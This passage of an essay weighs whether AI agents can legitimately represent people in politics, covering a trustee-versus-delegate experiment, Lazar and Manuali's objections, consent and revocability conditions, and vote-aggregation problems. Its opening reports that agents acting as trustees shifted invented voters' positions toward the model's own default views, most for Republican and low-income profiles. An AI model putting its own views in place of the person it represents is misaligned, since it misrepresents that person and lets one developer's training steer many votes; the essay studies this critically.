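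Support for restricting carbon emissions, on which experts largely agree, rose from 75 per cent in the delegate condition to nearly 100 per cent in the trustee condition. On contested policies, the trustees' answers moved towards each model's default, which is the answer it gave when given no information about a voter. Agreement with this default rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet.

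The change varied widely between groups. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of the Republican profiles agreed with the default 19 per cent of the time in the delegate condition and nearly 62 per cent in the trustee condition. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 per cent for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000.

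Because the voters were invented, nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them well or whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly. The models are also older than the ones people would use now. Still, the pattern suggests a difference between Burke and an AI trustee. Burke was one of hundreds of members of the House of Commons, and the voters of Bristol could replace him. If millions of people used trustees built on the same model, one company's training decisions could influence all their votes in the same direction.

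### Predicting a choice and holding a mandate

A perfect delegate in the older sense would avoid this problem by always predicting correctly what its user would choose, but accurate prediction is neither sufficient nor necessary for acting in someone's name. A man may know how his wife will vote, but he cannot cast her vote unless she has appointed him as her proxy. If she appoints him and he marks the wrong box by mistake, the vote still counts as hers. Low and Duys acknowledge the worry that learning someone's preferences is "a long way from holding a mandate to act for them".

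Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that even AI agents that predicted people's preferences well would not provide several of the things they value in democracy. They allow that such agents might be more faithful to citizens' preferences than many politicians are, and that the experiment is worth running.

For Lazar and Manuali, authorisation includes citizens' continuing control over those who act for them. Participation matters too, since nobody develops civic virtues by leaving politics to a machine. People also change their minds when they meet others who disagree with them, which they think is valuable in itself. An agent that works from last year's survey treats its user's opinions as fixed. Interviewing the user regularly would help, but she still would not have met people who disagree with her.

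In the 2026 experiment, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had represented them, compared with 15.4 points after direct discussion. So people may reconsider their views even when an agent speaks for them, although the difference was statistically significant. The opponents in the direct discussions were also AI systems, so the experiment could not measure what people gain from meeting one another.

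Lazar and Manuali also argue that the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. Everyone can understand a majority vote and check the count. If a language model combines people's views into a statement, nobody can inspect the rule it followed or be sure that it would produce the same statement again. They conclude that using AI agents as political representatives seems "a bad idea". Their objection to having a model combine people's views is strong, but it applies less to an agent that only states its user's view and leaves the decision to an ordinary vote.

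### What would turn an agent into a representative

Suppose a city consults benefit recipients about home visits, and a recipient called Marta wants an AI agent to take part for her.

Marta must first consent. If the city built an agent for every recipient from their case files, the agents might predict the recipients' views very well, but none of the recipients would have appointed one. Her consent must also be free. It would count for little if the city ignored anyone who did not use an agent, or if her only choice was an agent that the welfare department designed.

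The agent also needs a defined scope. Marta might tell it to oppose unannounced visits, suggest telephone interviews and agree to nothing that could delay payments. Habermolt's agents have a looser scope, because they join any deliberation they are confident enough about. In the proposal that AI Frontiers published, an AI proxy would ask its owner when it was unsure of her position, and she would decide how often it should consult her. Marta could then let it guess her views on the length of an online form but not on her payments.

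Revocability means she can correct or dismiss the agent in time to affect the city's decision. The city would have to announce when it will decide and accept corrections until then. She should also get a new chance to refuse when the supplier replaces the underlying model, since she may have agreed because of how the old one behaved.

Finally, she has to know what happened. She could get a short report of what the agent said, what it conceded and what the city decided.

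Consent and scope together can make the agent's statement count as Marta's even if she never reads the report. The woman who gave her brother a power of attorney over her flat may likewise hear nothing until he has sold it, and the sale is still hers. Requiring all four conditions before a statement counts as Marta's would therefore hold software to a stricter standard than people. The other two conditions matter for representation in Pitkin's fuller sense, which requires that Marta's wishes can affect what her representative does. Habermolt users who do not return have not necessarily cancelled their mandates, but their agents respond only to what they said in the first interview.

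### Whether many mandates represent a public

Even if personal agents met all four conditions, together they might not represent benefit recipients as a group, partly because most recipients might not appoint one. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI proxies for people who own shares through investment funds. It reports that only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined a pilot in which the fund manager Vanguard let them choose a voting policy. An AI proxy would take less effort than studying each vote, so more people might accept one. But if a fund created proxies for the other 98 per cent without asking, it would be predicting their votes without a mandate.

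Errors by individual agents can also combine to reverse a majority. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 recipients support a proposal and 520 oppose it. The agents misjudge 10 of the supporters and 50 of the opponents, perhaps because the underlying model is biased towards the proposal. They are right about 94 per cent of people, but they report 520 in favour and 480 against. Each recipient could reasonably be satisfied with an agent that is right so often, but the group would still get the opposite of what most of its members wanted.

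Even perfectly accurate agents need a rule for combining their predictions. Fulay and colleagues weight each shareholder's probability of supporting a proposal in proportion to her investment, then add up the results. They also mention that a fund could first round each person's probability to a yes or a no. Suppose three shareholders with equal investments have probabilities of 60, 60 and 10 per cent. The proposal wins by two votes to one with rounding, but fails without it because support averages 43 per cent.

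Rankings like Habermolt's face a similar problem. Suppose three agents rank statements A, B and C. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA, and the third CAB. Two agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever statement the algorithm selects, a majority prefers another one.

Marta has authorised her agent to speak for her, and perhaps to vote, but this does not settle which rule the city should use or mean that she has agreed to a formula chosen by the platform's developers. The people who use the agents could adopt a rule themselves, or a legislature with authority over them could adopt one, which would bring back the chain of delegation. The rule would also have to cover recipients without agents and limit the influence of those who instruct their agents to talk the most.

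Similarly, both sides in a lawsuit may have excellent lawyers who faithfully follow their instructions, but the court does not decide on behalf of both clients together. It gets its authority to decide from the law. If the city's recipients all had faithful agents, each could be well represented in the discussion, but the result would still need authority from somewhere else.
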